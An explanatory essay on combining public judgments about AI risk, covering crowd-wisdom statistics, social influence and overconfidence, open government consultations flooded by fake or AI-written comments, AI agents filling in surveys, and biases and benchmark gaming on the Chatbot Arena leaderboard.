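# Combining Public Judgment About AI Risks Without Amplifying Confident Noise

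## What is being combined, and how crowds go wrong

Combining many people's judgments into one result is an old problem in statistics and politics. In 1907 the British scientist Francis Galton reported on a competition to guess the weight of an ox at a livestock fair, where the middle guess of nearly 800 fell within one per cent of the true weight. Statisticians and psychologists now call this effect the wisdom of crowds. Elections also combine many judgments, but nobody can check the result against a measurement to see whether the voters were right.

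Both problems arise with AI risks, which include deliberate misuse, accidents, loss of human control over powerful systems, and slower harms such as mass unemployment. Knowledge about these risks is scattered among programmers, nurses, teachers, bank staff and many others who see AI systems at work. A few people talk about the subject a great deal, and some of what they say is confident noise, meaning judgments that people state forcefully or repeat often but that carry no information about the question. Whether this noise outweighs the scattered knowledge depends largely on the aggregation rule, the procedure that turns many individual judgments into one result, such as a mean, a vote count or a market price.

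### Three kinds of question

Some questions about AI risk have answers that people can check, now or later. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from ForecastBench, a public set of questions for comparing human and machine forecasters. The question was whether people would widely blame an AI cyberattack, before 2025, for an infrastructure disaster costing a G20 country more than $1 billion. It had a definite yes-or-no answer by 1 January 2025.

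Other questions are about values or priorities, such as how long patients should wait for a diagnostic AI system while its makers test it for rare, dangerous errors. Evidence is relevant, but two people who agree on all of it can still give different answers because one minds the wait more.

A crowd can also supply new ideas, such as a cheap safeguard or a kind of failure that only a hospital technician has noticed. These can't be averaged. *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds* (Becker, 2018) points out that two poor solutions won't necessarily combine into a good one, even though two inaccurate estimates can average out to an accurate one. Adding more estimators soon stops improving the average, because averaging doesn't remove the errors they share, but each extra person who proposes solutions adds another chance of hitting the best one. The hard part is then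 finding the good proposal among thousands.

Real disputes mix forecasts, value choices and new ideas. The question "Should governments pause the training of the most powerful AI systems?" involves a forecast (how likely is a disaster without a pause?) and a value choice (how much risk is worth how much benefit?), and it leaves room for new ideas about how a pause might work. A yes-or-no vote produces a single number, so nobody can tell whether the voters disagreed about the danger or about how much danger to accept.

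### Three tests for a method

Accuracy is how close the combined judgment comes to a fact that someone can later check. It matters most for forecasts, where researchers usually measure it with the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. If a forecaster put the chance of that AI cyberattack at 10 per cent, the score is (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01 if it does not happen and (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 if it does. Lower is better, and a person who answers 50 per cent to everything scores 0.25 whatever happens. Forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they really believe, so exaggerating worsens their expected score. A single score means little, since events that a careful forecaster puts at 10 per cent will sometimes happen, so researchers average over many questions.

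A result is legitimate if the people affected, including those who lost, have reason to accept it as fairly reached. Legitimacy matters most for value choices, where no later fact can settle who was right. Acceptance alone is not enough, because people may accept a rigged vote without knowing it was rigged.

Manipulation resistance is how much effort or money it takes to move the result dishonestly. Any method needs some of it once a company, government or campaign stands to gain from the outcome. The need is perhaps greatest in the search for new ideas, because people can eventually check a rigged forecast against what happened, but they may never notice a good proposal hidden among a thousand planted ones.

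### Why averaging works

For numerical estimates there is an exact account of what a crowd gains by averaging. It is known as the diversity prediction theorem, and it holds for any set of guesses whatever:

crowd error = average individual error − diversity

Crowd error is the squared distance between the average guess and the truth. Individual error is the squared distance between one person's guess and the truth, which the formula averages over everyone. Diversity is the variance of the guesses, or the average squared distance between each guess and the average guess.

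If the true value is 40 and the guesses are 20, 30, 50 and 60, the individual squared errors are 400, 100, 100 and 400, which average 250. The average guess is 40, so the diversity is also 250, and the crowd error is 250 − 250 = 0. Each person was wrong by at least 10, but the crowd was exactly right because the low and high guesses cancelled out.

The proof starts by writing each person's error as the sum of two differences, their guess minus the crowd's average and that average minus the truth. We then square this sum and average it over the crowd. The cross term vanishes because differences from an average always sum to zero, which leaves diversity plus crowd error.

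Since diversity is never negative, the squared error of the average guess is never larger than the members' average squared error, though the best member may still be more accurate. The identity also covers probability forecasts, because the Brier score is a squared error. If forecasters disagree at all, their mean probability gets a better Brier score than they do on average.

### Errors that the whole crowd shares

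Now suppose the truth is still 40 but the guesses are 10, 15, 25 and 30. The average guess is 20, half the true value. The average individual error is 462.5 and the diversity is 62.5, so the crowd error is 462.5 − 62.5 = 400. Averaging removed the differences between people's errors but not the error they had in common. Recruiting more people of the same kind does not reduce this shared bias, an error most of the crowd makes in the same direction.

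People could easily make such an error about AI by relying on what they last saw. In late 2024 the computer security researcher Nicholas Carlini (2025) asked readers of a personal website to make thirty forecasts about AI in 2027 and 2030. Carlini thought their guesses about the future price of using AI models were far too pessimistic, and would have expected them to be five to ten times lower on average. On programming contests, some readers' highest plausible figure for 2027 was below the level Carlini thought AI had probably reached when the survey opened. Carlini found the mistake forgivable, because anyone who had last tried a chatbot in early 2023 would rightly remember it as a poor programmer.

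### Outliers, and the choice between mean and median

A few wild answers can spoil a mean. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, asked 144 students in Zurich six factual questions and paid them for good answers. Before anyone saw anyone else's answer, the crowd's results looked like this:

| Question | True value | Mean | Median |
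|---|---|---|---|
| Population density of Switzerland (per km²) | 184 | 2,644 | 130 |
| Length of the Swiss–Italian border (km) | 734 | 1,959 | 300 |
| Growth in Zurich's population, 2006 | 10,067 | 26,773 | 10,000 |
| Murders in Switzerland, 2006 | 198 | 838 | 170 |
| Rapes in Switzerland, 2006 | 639 | 1,017 | 250 |
| Assaults in Switzerland, 2006 | 9,272 | 135,051 | 4,000 |

Most people guessed low and a handful guessed enormously high, so the mean was too high on all six questions. The median, the middle answer when all are in order, was closer on five of them but too low on all six. This is another example of shared bias, because using the median limits the effect of the few very high guesses but doesn't correct the majority's low ones.

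A few extreme answers can also distort the mean of probabilities, though less severely because probabilities are bounded. Alur and colleagues report that on 498 ForecastBench questions, the median answer of a public survey had a Brier score of 0.1450 and the mean had 0.1586 (lower is better). Each question had about 49 answers. If 45 people put an unlikely event at 2 per cent and four put it at 90 per cent, the median is 2 per cent and the mean is just over 9. Among superforecasters, people with a record of unusual accuracy in earlier tournaments, the choice hardly mattered (0.1110 for the median, 0.1123 for the mean), presumably because few of them give wild answers. Using the median instead of the mean for the public closed more than a quarter of the gap with the superforecasters' median.

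The median discards outlying answers whether they are informed or not, so when four people in 49 know something the others do not, it loses what they know. Some of the Zurich outliers were jokes. Lorenz and colleagues removed four answers as "fun moves", in which students entered absurdly large numbers, in some cases to see how far they could push up the group's mean. Those students wanted only amusement, but one dishonest person could move an average just as easily.

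### When people copy one another

The Zurich students answered each question five times, in groups of twelve. Between rounds, students in one condition saw the group's mean, those in another saw everyone's answers, and those in a control condition saw neither. When students could see this information, their guesses moved closer together, but the crowd's error did not fall significantly. The true answer also ended up nearer the edge of the range of guesses, so someone consulting the group would have found close agreement around a wrong answer. The students who saw this information also became more confident than those in the control condition.

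The diversity identity helps explain this result, because if diversity falls while crowd error stays the same, average individual error must have fallen too. Suppose the true value is 40 and the guesses are 20, 30, 50 and 60. If each person moves halfway to the average, the guesses become 30, 35, 45 and 50. Average squared individual error drops from 250 to 62.5, diversity drops by the same amount, and the crowd's average stays at 40. This kind of copying makes individuals more accurate without improving the crowd's estimate, and it does harm when an onlooker mistakes the new agreement for new evidence.

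Copying can also improve the crowd. In an experiment published in 2017, Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola asked 1,360 people online to estimate such things as the calories in a plate of food. They worked in groups of 40 and had two chances to revise their guesses. In some groups, everyone had the same number of contacts and saw the average of those contacts' guesses. The error of these groups' mean fell by 10 per cent and that of their median by 12 per cent, while control groups who saw no other guesses did not improve significantly. People whose first guesses were good tended to revise them less than people whose first guesses were bad, so the better guessers pulled the group towards them.

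In other groups, one randomly chosen person had far more contacts than anyone else, and the result depended on that person's first guess. When that guess pulled the group towards the truth, the error of the group's mean fell by 43 per cent, and when it pulled the group away, the error rose by 19 per cent. Centola said in *Penn Study*, a university news article (Lerner, 2017), that people in this central position misled their groups more often than they helped them. But in Becker's dissertation, groups with a central person did not reliably gain or lose accuracy over all trials.

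How far this carries over is uncertain. In a second experiment in the dissertation, on financial forecasts, individuals became more accurate but the group average barely changed. In *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants and found that whether equal or concentrated influence works better depends on how the first guesses are distributed. Equal influence gave the smaller error when the guesses spread evenly around a centre, but concentrated influence did better when they had a long tail of huge values. This is because a person picked at random is unlikely to have made one of the few absurd guesses that can badly distort an equal-weight mean.

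Lorenz and colleagues take their results as a reason to collect estimates before people influence one another. Becker prefers to manage who hears whom, and thinks that groups of twelve were too small to reveal the improvement. An organiser can partly combine these approaches by recording everyone's first answer privately and then letting people talk, which at least makes it possible to check whether talking helped. Public argument about AI has no such record, and a few prominent people reach most of the audience.

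### When listeners take confidence for knowledge

Carlini's survey asked readers to answer each question with a range they were 90 per cent sure would contain the answer, instead of a single number. Over many questions, the ranges of a person who judges their own uncertainty well should contain the answer about nine times in ten.

When Carlini published readers' answers in February 2025, it was too early to grade them, but their ranges already showed that many were overconfident. One question asked what percentage of the other entrants the best AI system would have beaten in a well-known programming contest. The readers' ranges were so narrow and scattered that at most half of them could contain the true figure, whatever it was. A range of 0 to 100 would have been certain to contain it. On the value of the leading AI companies, a few people were 90 per cent sure the figure was between $300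 billion and $500 billion, while one cautious reader gave a range of $2 billion to $20 trillion. Carlini found overconfidence on every question, both among readers who expected AI to transform everything and among those who thought it a fad.

Listeners can discount overconfidence, but they may need feedback on the speaker's accuracy to do so. Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, had 184 people guess strangers' weights from photographs with help from a fictional adviser, who was either about 95 per cent or about 30 per cent confident, and either right or wrong. When participants learned the true weight after each of the early rounds, they rated the confident but inaccurate adviser low on credibility. In a second study, where this feedback was missing or cost money, confident advisers were influential whether or not they were right. The more confident an adviser sounded,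 the less willing people were to pay to see the adviser's record.

Gradassi, van den Bos and Molleman (2026), in *Own and others' confidence in social information use*, measured how people's revisions depend on their own confidence and someone else's. Participants estimated the number of animals in a picture, saw one other person's estimate and confidence, and could then revise. On average they moved 37 per cent of the way towards the other person's estimate. When they were unsure themselves and the other person was sure, they moved 50 per cent of the way. The other person's confidence had less than half as much effect on participants who already felt certain. The pattern was the same, though weaker, when people predicted state results in the 2020 American presidential election.

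Disputes about AI risk are close to the worst case in these experiments. Most people are unsure, and feedback on the gravest dangers is years away or will come too late to be useful. Forecasts that resolve within months are the main exception, because they let listeners check a confident speaker's record.

### Who takes part, and whether they are real

Carlini's respondents were readers of one researcher's website who chose to fill in a long form. One of them explained a forecast of no self-driving cars in 2029 by suggesting that everybody might be dead, and Carlini remarked that this reflected the audience. Self-selection is not always a problem for forecasts or new ideas, because the volunteers may be the people who know most. It is more serious for a value choice, because a patient or a warehouse worker who never heard of the survey has little reason to accept its result. A hundred thousand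 volunteers may represent the public less well than a thousand people chosen at random.

Volunteers may also be organised, for example by a group that sends its members a prepared answer to submit. They are real people and entitled to their opinion, but they have not judged the question independently, so a rule that counts each answer as separate evidence will give their answers too much weight.

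In a fake-account attack, also called a Sybil attack, one actor takes part as many people. Suppose a hundred honest participants put the chance of some AI disaster at 10 per cent on average, and one person adds a hundred accounts that all answer 90. The mean jumps to 50. The median can withstand a single false answer, but not enough of them. Fifty such accounts would raise it only to about the 75th percentile of the honest answers, but with a hundred the attacker can set it almost at will. If participants can see the running result, honest ones may also copy the fake answers or become more confident because of them. Organisers can make fake accounts harder to create by requiring a phone number, a payment or proof of identity, but each requirement turns away some honest people, often those with the least money or the most reason to stay anonymous.

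## Open government consultations on AI: comments with no rule for combining them

A government that wants the public's views on AI usually publishes a notice inviting anyone to comment by a certain date, and officials read the responses. People decide for themselves whether to respond and can raise any point. There is no rule for combining the comments, so officials judge what to conclude from them and need not give a thousand similar letters more weight than one long technical submission.

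Government consultations on AI often draw few responses. *Lost in Translation* (2025) compared three national consultations, counting 510 comments in Australia, 326 in the United States and 73 in Colombia, and concluded that they had little effect on policy. But two consultations that closed in early 2025 drew more than 10,000 responses each.

### The US AI Action Plan

In February 2025 the White House science office asked for ideas for an AI Action Plan, which would set out the new Trump administration's AI policy. The notice in the Federal Register (2025) invited companies, universities, state, local and tribal governments and "any other interested parties" to suggest priorities. In April the White House (2025) published the comments.

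The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, used AI to analyse all 10,068 submissions and described the results in *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025). Individuals sent 9,313 of them, or 93 per cent, and about 40 per cent of these people were anonymous or used an obvious pseudonym. More than nine in ten individual submissions were very short, negative and without substantive proposals. About 95 per cent concerned copyright, and many of these discussed its effects on artists. IFP judged 721 submissions from organisations most likely to contain policy ideas, and extracted 4,784 recommendations in all. The most common topics were standards and regulation, infrastructure, and data and intellectual property. Another 605 recommendations concerned gathering evidence about AI risks, which the leading AI developers tended to avoid discussing.

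The administration released its plan in July 2025. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, compared it with 755 comments from organisations (its count differs slightly from IFP's). The plan matched common requests for AI education, more energy and data centres, and cooperation between government and industry. It contained nothing on copyright, a federal privacy law or guardrails for high-risk uses, which were also among the most common requests. It gave high priority to fighting "woke AI", which few organisations had mentioned. The matches are weak evidence that the comments influenced the plan, because the administration had already issued executive orders on AI education and might have chosen the same policies anyway.

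### The UK consultation on copyright and AI

Between December 2024 and February 2025 the UK government asked how copyright law should treat the training of AI models on creative works. It offered four options and stated a preference for an exception that would let developers use works unless the right holders opted out. It received 11,520 responses, 10,110 through an online survey and the rest by email.

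The government had promised that a human would read every response without AI. According to its *Copyright and artificial intelligence statement of progress* (2025), about 80 officials did so, recording the themes and the positive or negative views in each answer. They found that more than 3,000 responses used template letters or template survey answers that interested organisations had circulated. The survey responses divided as follows:

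| Option | Share of survey responses |
|---|---|
| Require licences in all cases | 88% |
| Leave the law as it is | 7% |
| Exception with opt-out (the government's preference) | 3% |
| Broad exception without opt-out | 0.5% |
| No preference given | 1.5% |

The templates did not create this majority. Even if all 3,000 had come through the survey and backed licensing, removing them would leave about 83 per cent in favour. The government pointed instead to the mix of respondents, since creators and the creative industries sent most of the responses. Most respondents from the technology sector favoured one of the two exceptions.

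In its *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the government dropped the opt-out exception as its preferred option, citing the strong views in the consultation, gaps in the evidence and rapid change in the industry. But it did not adopt the licensing option that most respondents had favoured, and said it would not reform copyright law until it was confident that a reform would meet its aims. The accompanying economic assessment named no preferred option, as the law firm Simmons & Simmons noted in *A masterclass in can-kicking*.

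### What the counts measure

The number of comments on each side depends on how many people hold a view and on how likely each of them is to write in. Suppose that, in a population of a million, 10 per cent strongly oppose a proposal and 90 per cent mildly favour it. Campaign groups send the opponents a template letter, and one in a hundred submits it. The supporters hear of the consultation only by chance, and one in ten thousand responds. Officials receive 1,000 comments against the proposal and 90 in favour, so about 92 per cent of respondents oppose a proposal that 90 per cent of the population favour.

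Officials can't correct for self-selection afterwards because they don't know how likely each kind of person was to respond. The UK figures therefore can't show whether the wider public agreed with the artists, though most people may well have. A survey of a random sample could have shown whether they did.

Repeated letters show that a group cares enough to organise. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) proposes that agencies count form letters as a sign of how much an issue matters to the public, without treating each one as independent technical evidence.

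A good idea that only one person sends has the opposite problem, because no repetition draws attention to it. Filtering by length may remove it. For *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) collected 13,698 comments that US agencies had received on AI and cut them to 2,664 substantive ones, mostly by dropping 10,452 short comments, 8,327 of them from individuals. This was reasonable for a study of the evidence that commenters cite, but an official who used the same filter would lose a hospital technician's one-paragraph warning.

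### Sorting comments with language models

Language models can read every comment, however short, and agencies have begun to use them. Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026) note in *DOCKET*, a study of 42.3 million comments on US federal regulations, that at least seven agencies report using AI tools to help analyse comments.

The models are good at telling whether a comment is for or against a proposal, but they often disagree about its main theme. In *When Models Disagree*, Najera, Moon and colleagues (2026) gave four models 1,260 comments on a rule about the foods that shops must stock if they accept food stamps. On 150 comments the researchers had labelled by hand, the models correctly identified support or opposition 93 to 96 per cent of the time. All four agreed on the main theme of only 1.4 per cent of the comments. One convenience-store worker wrote that minimum stock levels would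 leave perishable food to spoil. One model labelled this as inventory waste, another as a burden on small stores, and the other two as an effect on small business. None of the labels is wrong, but an official who reads only a table of themes would get a different idea of the commenters' concerns from each model.

Giving the models a list of 17 expert-written themes raised full agreement to 30 per cent. Their accuracy on themes still ranged from 41 to 70 per cent, and Najera and colleagues think the list mostly hid the disagreement. They suggest running several models and having people read the comments on which the models differ, which might also bring to light some of the unusual, one-off submissions.

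Summaries can also underrepresent minority opinions. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested language models' summaries of 1,000 opinions on US tariffs and 1,000 on how AI changes people's lives. Respondents also said whether they thought most Americans disagreed with them. A program trained on human ratings then scored, from 0 to 1, how well each summary captured each opinion. Opinions from people who thought they were in the minority scored lower with every model, by up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI. Opinions that software flagged as unusual, such as the view that tariffs restart useful conversations about race, scored 0.03 to 0.04 lower on average. For randomly chosen groups of opinions, the gap was at most 0.002. The differences are small, and the scoring program agreed only moderately with human raters, but nearly all of them are in the same direction.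 In a wider test of 18 models, summaries stopped improving once a model had about 100 opinions to read, far fewer than either consultation received.

### The net neutrality fakes

All of this assumes that real people sent the comments. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecommunications regulator, received more than 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rules that stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites or charging companies for faster delivery. In 2021 the New York Attorney General's office reported that nearly 18 million of them were fake (Arbel, 2021, Associated Press).

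A campaign funded by the broadband industry produced 8.5 million of the fake comments. Internet providers paid marketing companies more than $4 million to gather support, and the companies fabricated it, at about 50 cents per fake comment. The investigators found no evidence that the providers knew, according to Today's General Counsel's *AG Report* (2021). There were fakes on the other side too, and one college student in California apparently submitted 7.7 million comments, as the Daily Beast reported in *The FCC Got 22 Million Comments on Net Neutrality*. The Attorney General obtained $4.4 million in penalties and repaid profits from the violators, about as much as the providers had spent.

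The flood of fake comments probably did not change the FCC's decision, since its chairman already favoured repeal. Unusually, the FCC also cited individual comments in its answers, but Spangher and colleagues report that a researcher later traced only about 1,200 links between comments and answers. Millions of fakes could make the number of comments meaningless, but a fake that repeated a slogan gave officials no new argument to answer.

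### Comments and survey answers written by AI

Language models can give each fake comment its own wording, so officials can no longer rely on identical text to detect them. In June 2025, after more than 20,000 comments opposed rules to phase down gas heaters, the board of Southern California's air regulator voted 7–5 against the rules, *Did Fake Comments Sink SoCal Clean Heat Rules?* reported. Public records showed that the comments came through CiviClick, a company that advertises an "AI-powered" advocacy platform, according to a Los Angeles Times story republished by Government Technology. The regulator's staff examined language patterns and metadata and then contacted about 175 of the senders. Five replied, and three of them said they had not sent a comment, according to Planning Magazine. Five replies are too few to estimate how many of the 20,000 were fake, and the staff never established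 that AI had written them.

Spangher and colleagues asked several AI models to comment on proposed US rules in 558 dockets (the official files on each rule) and compared the results with the comments people had sent. Between 65 and 80 per cent of the stylistic features in the models' comments also appeared in human ones, but only 18 to 30 per cent of the models' claims matched a claim a person had made. About 5 per cent of the models' claims opposed a proposal outright, against 30 per cent of people's, and the models rarely argued from experience. Most of the models agreed more with government and industry commenters than with labour unions. A worker who asks a chatbot to draft a comment may therefore send a milder argument than they had in mind. The strongest model tested was GPT-5, from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

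If officials replace open comments with an online survey, AI agents can operate a web browser and fill it in unaided. Panda, Chona and colleagues (2026), in *The Race between Agentic AI Capabilities and Data Quality Control*, ran three small, freely downloadable models through a test survey 600 times. The models passed every attention check, a question meant to catch careless respondents, on the survey's two main pages, partly because the page code described what each field was for.

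Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, tested nine agents on a survey about AI that had paid human participants £0.75 each. One agent cost 4 cents per survey, and those running on the researchers' own computer cost only electricity. Every agent failed at least one check, but no single check caught them all. Google's reCAPTCHA flagged two commercial agents every time and missed several others. Hidden instructions in the page caught all the free agents but almost none of the commercial ones. Recording pastes exposed two agents in every run but would also flag many people. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (2026) describes a pilot study in which 45 per cent of participants copied or pasted on a page with an open question.

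The best signal was the agents' open-text answers, which differed from human answers much more than their timing or ratings did. Tests with moving images also still worked on many agents. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) cites a study in which 98 per cent of people but only 17 per cent of agents passed a video check. Such tests need not turn many people away. In *Dynamic Optical Test for Bot Identification (DOT-BI)* (2025), 181 of 182 managers correctly read a number in a video. But a real person can still watch the video and then paste in a chatbot's answer. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (2026) cites a study in which 34 per cent of participants on a large crowd-work platform admitted using language models for open questions.

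Researchers disagree about how often AI agents already take surveys. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, found that between 6 and 41 per cent of participants on seven platforms failed tests meant to detect AI, compared with 2.4 per cent of people tested in person. Another team judged that agents had probably completed fewer than 1 per cent of about 4,800 responses across 12 platforms, according to the newsletter *AI Chatbot Integrity, AAPOR 2026 and AI Day for Federal Statistics* (2026). Two members of that team work for Prolific, which sells access to survey participants, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* Part of the difference may come from real people who let a chatbot answer for them.

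### The case for open calls

Defenders of open calls reply that officials are not supposed to count comments. When a US agency makes a binding rule, it must by law invite and consider "data, views, or arguments," and courts expect it to answer the significant ones. A significant argument therefore requires one answer, whether it appears in a thousand letters or only one.

Agencies sometimes change rules in response to comments. Spangher and colleagues used language models to link comments to the final text of rules. They judged that agencies had taken wording directly from 11 per cent of the comments linked to revised provisions and 26 per cent of those linked to new ones. Human reviewers confirmed 80 per cent of a sample of these cases. But Tran and colleagues cite a study of 854 federal rules, which found that the binding text did not change in about two-thirds of the cases where an agency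 cited a comment. Agencies may acknowledge some comments mainly to protect a rule in court.

An open call can also reach people whom a sample would miss. If one person in 100,000 knows about a particular fault in a medical AI system, a random sample of 1,000 has about a 1 per cent chance of including anyone who does. That person can write in to an open call. Spangher and colleagues classed 30 per cent of comments as technical, including nearly one in ten of those from individuals.

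Industry does not seem to dominate this supply of evidence, at least on AI. In the comments that Tran and colleagues studied, universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses, after adjusting for comment length. Civil society groups cited more than twice as many sources of all kinds. These figures measure what officials received in the comments, and companies can still lobby them.

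The legal duty to weigh arguments applies to binding rules, so it did not cover the AI Action Plan, which was advisory. Thousands of people wrote to the White House about copyright, but the plan did not mention it, although President Trump said in the launch speech that enforcing copyright should not hold back innovation. In Britain, an Act of Parliament required the government to publish a report considering each of its four copyright options. Respondents on every side could therefore read why they had not got what they wanted, which gave them more reason to accept the result as legitimate.

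## Chatbot Arena: plain votes on which AI is better

Chatbot Arena is a public website where anyone can compare AI models' answers and vote for the better one. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, started it in 2023. By January 2024 it had collected about 240,000 votes from 90,000 people (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, *Chatbot Arena*, 2024). It later became a company called LMArena, which shortened its name to Arena in early 2026. AI companies advertise their high rankings on the site, and traders on prediction markets bet on who will rank first.

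Arena has an exact rule for combining votes, whereas officials who read consultation responses have no rule for combining them. Arena has no information about its voters' expertise, so a beginner's vote counts as much as a specialist's.

*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes how a vote works. A visitor types any question or task, and the site picks two models and shows their answers side by side as "Model A" and "Model B". The visitor can continue the conversation for as long as they like, then picks a winner, calls a tie or marks both answers as bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, so voters can't go by a model's reputation or copy the previous voter, and the result depends on how they react to the answers.

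### From votes to scores

Simply counting wins would favour a model that happened to meet weak opponents. Arena instead uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method from 1952, which gives each model a score R so that

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

The 10 and the 400 come from the Elo system for rating chess players, which Arena used at first. If A has 1,300 points and B has 1,200, the exponent is −0.25. Since 10^(−0.25) is about 0.56, A should win 1/(1 + 0.56), or about 64 per cent, of their battles. A should win 50 per cent if their scores are equal, and about 91 per cent if A leads by 400 points.

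A computer finds the scores that make all the votes as likely as possible, counting a tie as half a win for each side. The scores can also be used to compare models that voters have never seen paired. If A is 100 points above B, and B is 100 above C, A should beat C about 76 per cent of the time. Only the differences between scores matter, because adding 50 points to every score would not change any prediction.

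Each score has a margin of error, which gives it a range. A model's rank is one plus the number of models whose whole range lies above its own, so models with similar scores can share a rank. More votes narrow these ranges, but they would not correct a bias that most voters shared, such as a preference for long answers.

### Do voters notice mistakes?

Chiang and colleagues tested the votes against more careful judgments of 160 randomly chosen battles between GPT-4-Turbo, then a leading model, and one of two weaker models. Graduate students at Berkeley rejudged the answers without knowing which model wrote them, spending three to five minutes on each battle and checking facts with search engines. The crowd agreed with these experts 73 to 83 per cent of the time, and the experts agreed with each other 79 to 90 per cent of the time. Some disagreement is unavoidable because many prompts have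 no single right answer. Chiang and colleagues attribute the remaining gap mostly to voters who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors.

These mistakes made the stronger model look less dominant. GPT-4-Turbo won 81 per cent of its battles against Llama-2-13B by the crowd's votes, but 87 and 89 per cent by the votes of the two experts. By the formula above, the crowd's votes give it a lead of about 250 points and the experts' votes about 350. The crowd still picked the right winner overall, but it would have more trouble with two nearly equal models.

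Surge AI reached a less favourable result when it analysed 500 votes and disagreed with 52 per cent of them. In one of its examples, the winning answer invented a line for Dorothy in *The Wizard of Oz*. Surge sells human evaluation of AI, so it has an interest in finding fault with free votes. Closely matched answers would also produce more disagreement than the lopsided pairs at Berkeley.

In *Style Over Substance* (2025), people also rated answers with factual errors higher than answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes. Rating accuracy separately from other qualities helped AI judges but did not significantly improve the crowd's ratings.

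Rankings also depend on what people ask. Chiang and colleagues had an AI judge compare GPT-4 with Llama-2-70B on 30 prompts from each of several topics. GPT-4 won 97 per cent of the time on programming games in Python but only 53 per cent on film recommendations. A ranking that relies on easy questions will therefore hide differences that matter for hard ones. The team also expected most voters to be hobbyists and researchers, and noted that the votes measure helpfulness but not safety.

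### Length, formatting and tone

In August 2024 the site's operators, LMSYS, tried to separate the content of models' answers from their presentation. *Does style matter?* (LMSYS, 2024) added each answer's length and its numbers of headings, lists and bold passages to the Bradley–Terry calculation. The calculation then estimates each feature's separate effect on votes and removes it from the models' scores.

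For each feature, the operators divided the difference between two answers by their total. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens (pieces of words) therefore count as nearly equal, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens count as very different. Length had by far the largest effect, with a coefficient of 0.249, against 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. Adjusting for all four moved some models a long way:

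| Model | Ordinary rank | Rank with style control |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 10 |

Style control may correct too much. A longer answer is sometimes better because it explains more, and style control then removes credit that the model deserved. The operators acknowledged this and said they hoped to run randomised trials, which could show voters the same content at different lengths.

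They later added emojis and tone to the adjustment, using an AI model to label each answer from very negative to very positive. In Arena's analysis, very positive answers beat neutral ones 64 per cent of the time, equivalent to a 100-point advantage, and beat negative ones 78 per cent of the time. Neutral answers lost more often than they won against every tone except negative. Even very negative answers beat neutral ones 54 per cent of the time, probably because some users ask the chatbot to insult them.

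These studies didn't measure how certain an answer sounded, so they are only indirect evidence about confident noise. They suggest that voters reward things a writer can add without knowing more about the subject. The same tastes can spread through training. *From Lists to Emojis* found that preference models, which learn from human choices and help train chatbots, favour lists, links, bold text and emojis. Biasing less than 1 per cent of the training data was enough to give such a model a significant bias.

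### The Llama 4 episode

In April 2025 Meta released its model Llama 4 Maverick. A reader of the newsletter thezvi pointed out that the announcement cited an Arena score of 1,417 for "an experimental chat version". According to *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*, that version ranked second on the leaderboard, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, but was not the version people could download.

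LMArena then published more than 2,000 of the model's battles. The Decoder (2025) reported that they showed long, heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons. Surge AI gives the example of a user who asked what time it was and got bold text, emojis and a bulleted list of options. In a statement quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2025), LMArena said that Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customised the model to please voters, and promised to change its policies.

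Meta replied that it experiments with many versions of its models. Arena's rules did not expressly forbid customised ones, and the model's name included the word "Experimental", as heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* noted. The version Meta released came 32nd when Arena added it. On Epoch AI's index of benchmark results, it ranked 15th of 101 at launch. The two lists contain different models, but the released model was not near second place on either. The experimental version's high rank came from real votes, because Meta had given voters more of what they liked.

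### Testing many versions in private

Three weeks later a group led by researchers at Cohere, an AI company whose models Arena ranks, published a broader criticism, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025). They examined 2 million battles and 243 models, and found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions before the Llama 4 release and Google had tested ten in early 2025. A company could then publish only the best version's score.

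Scores depend partly on luck, so the highest of several is too high on average. If ten equally good models each have a true score of 1,200, some will score higher through lucky votes, and a company that picks the top one will report more than 1,200. Singh and colleagues give inconsistent estimates of this effect. In their summary, testing ten versions adds about 100 points, but in their main text, testing 20 adds about 50.

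In a test on the real site, two identical copies of one Cohere model scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

Arena disputed much of this. *Feedback on Figure 7* objects that the simulation drew scores from a bell curve whose spread the researchers had chosen, and that this choice determined the result. In its reply, Arena estimated the gain from luck at about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, and said it would shrink to zero as new votes came in. It also noted that the margins of error for the two identical copies overlapped.

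Arena has the better case on luck alone. The higher of the two identical copies was only about eight points above their average, which is close to Arena's estimate. When a company chooses among different versions, the one with the most votes may just be the one that best suits voters' taste for long and cheerful answers, though Arena says this choice helps companies find their best model. Fresh votes won't correct for that taste. Willison thought Arena's first response missed the main problem, which is that a company can test dozens of models and quietly drop all but the winner.

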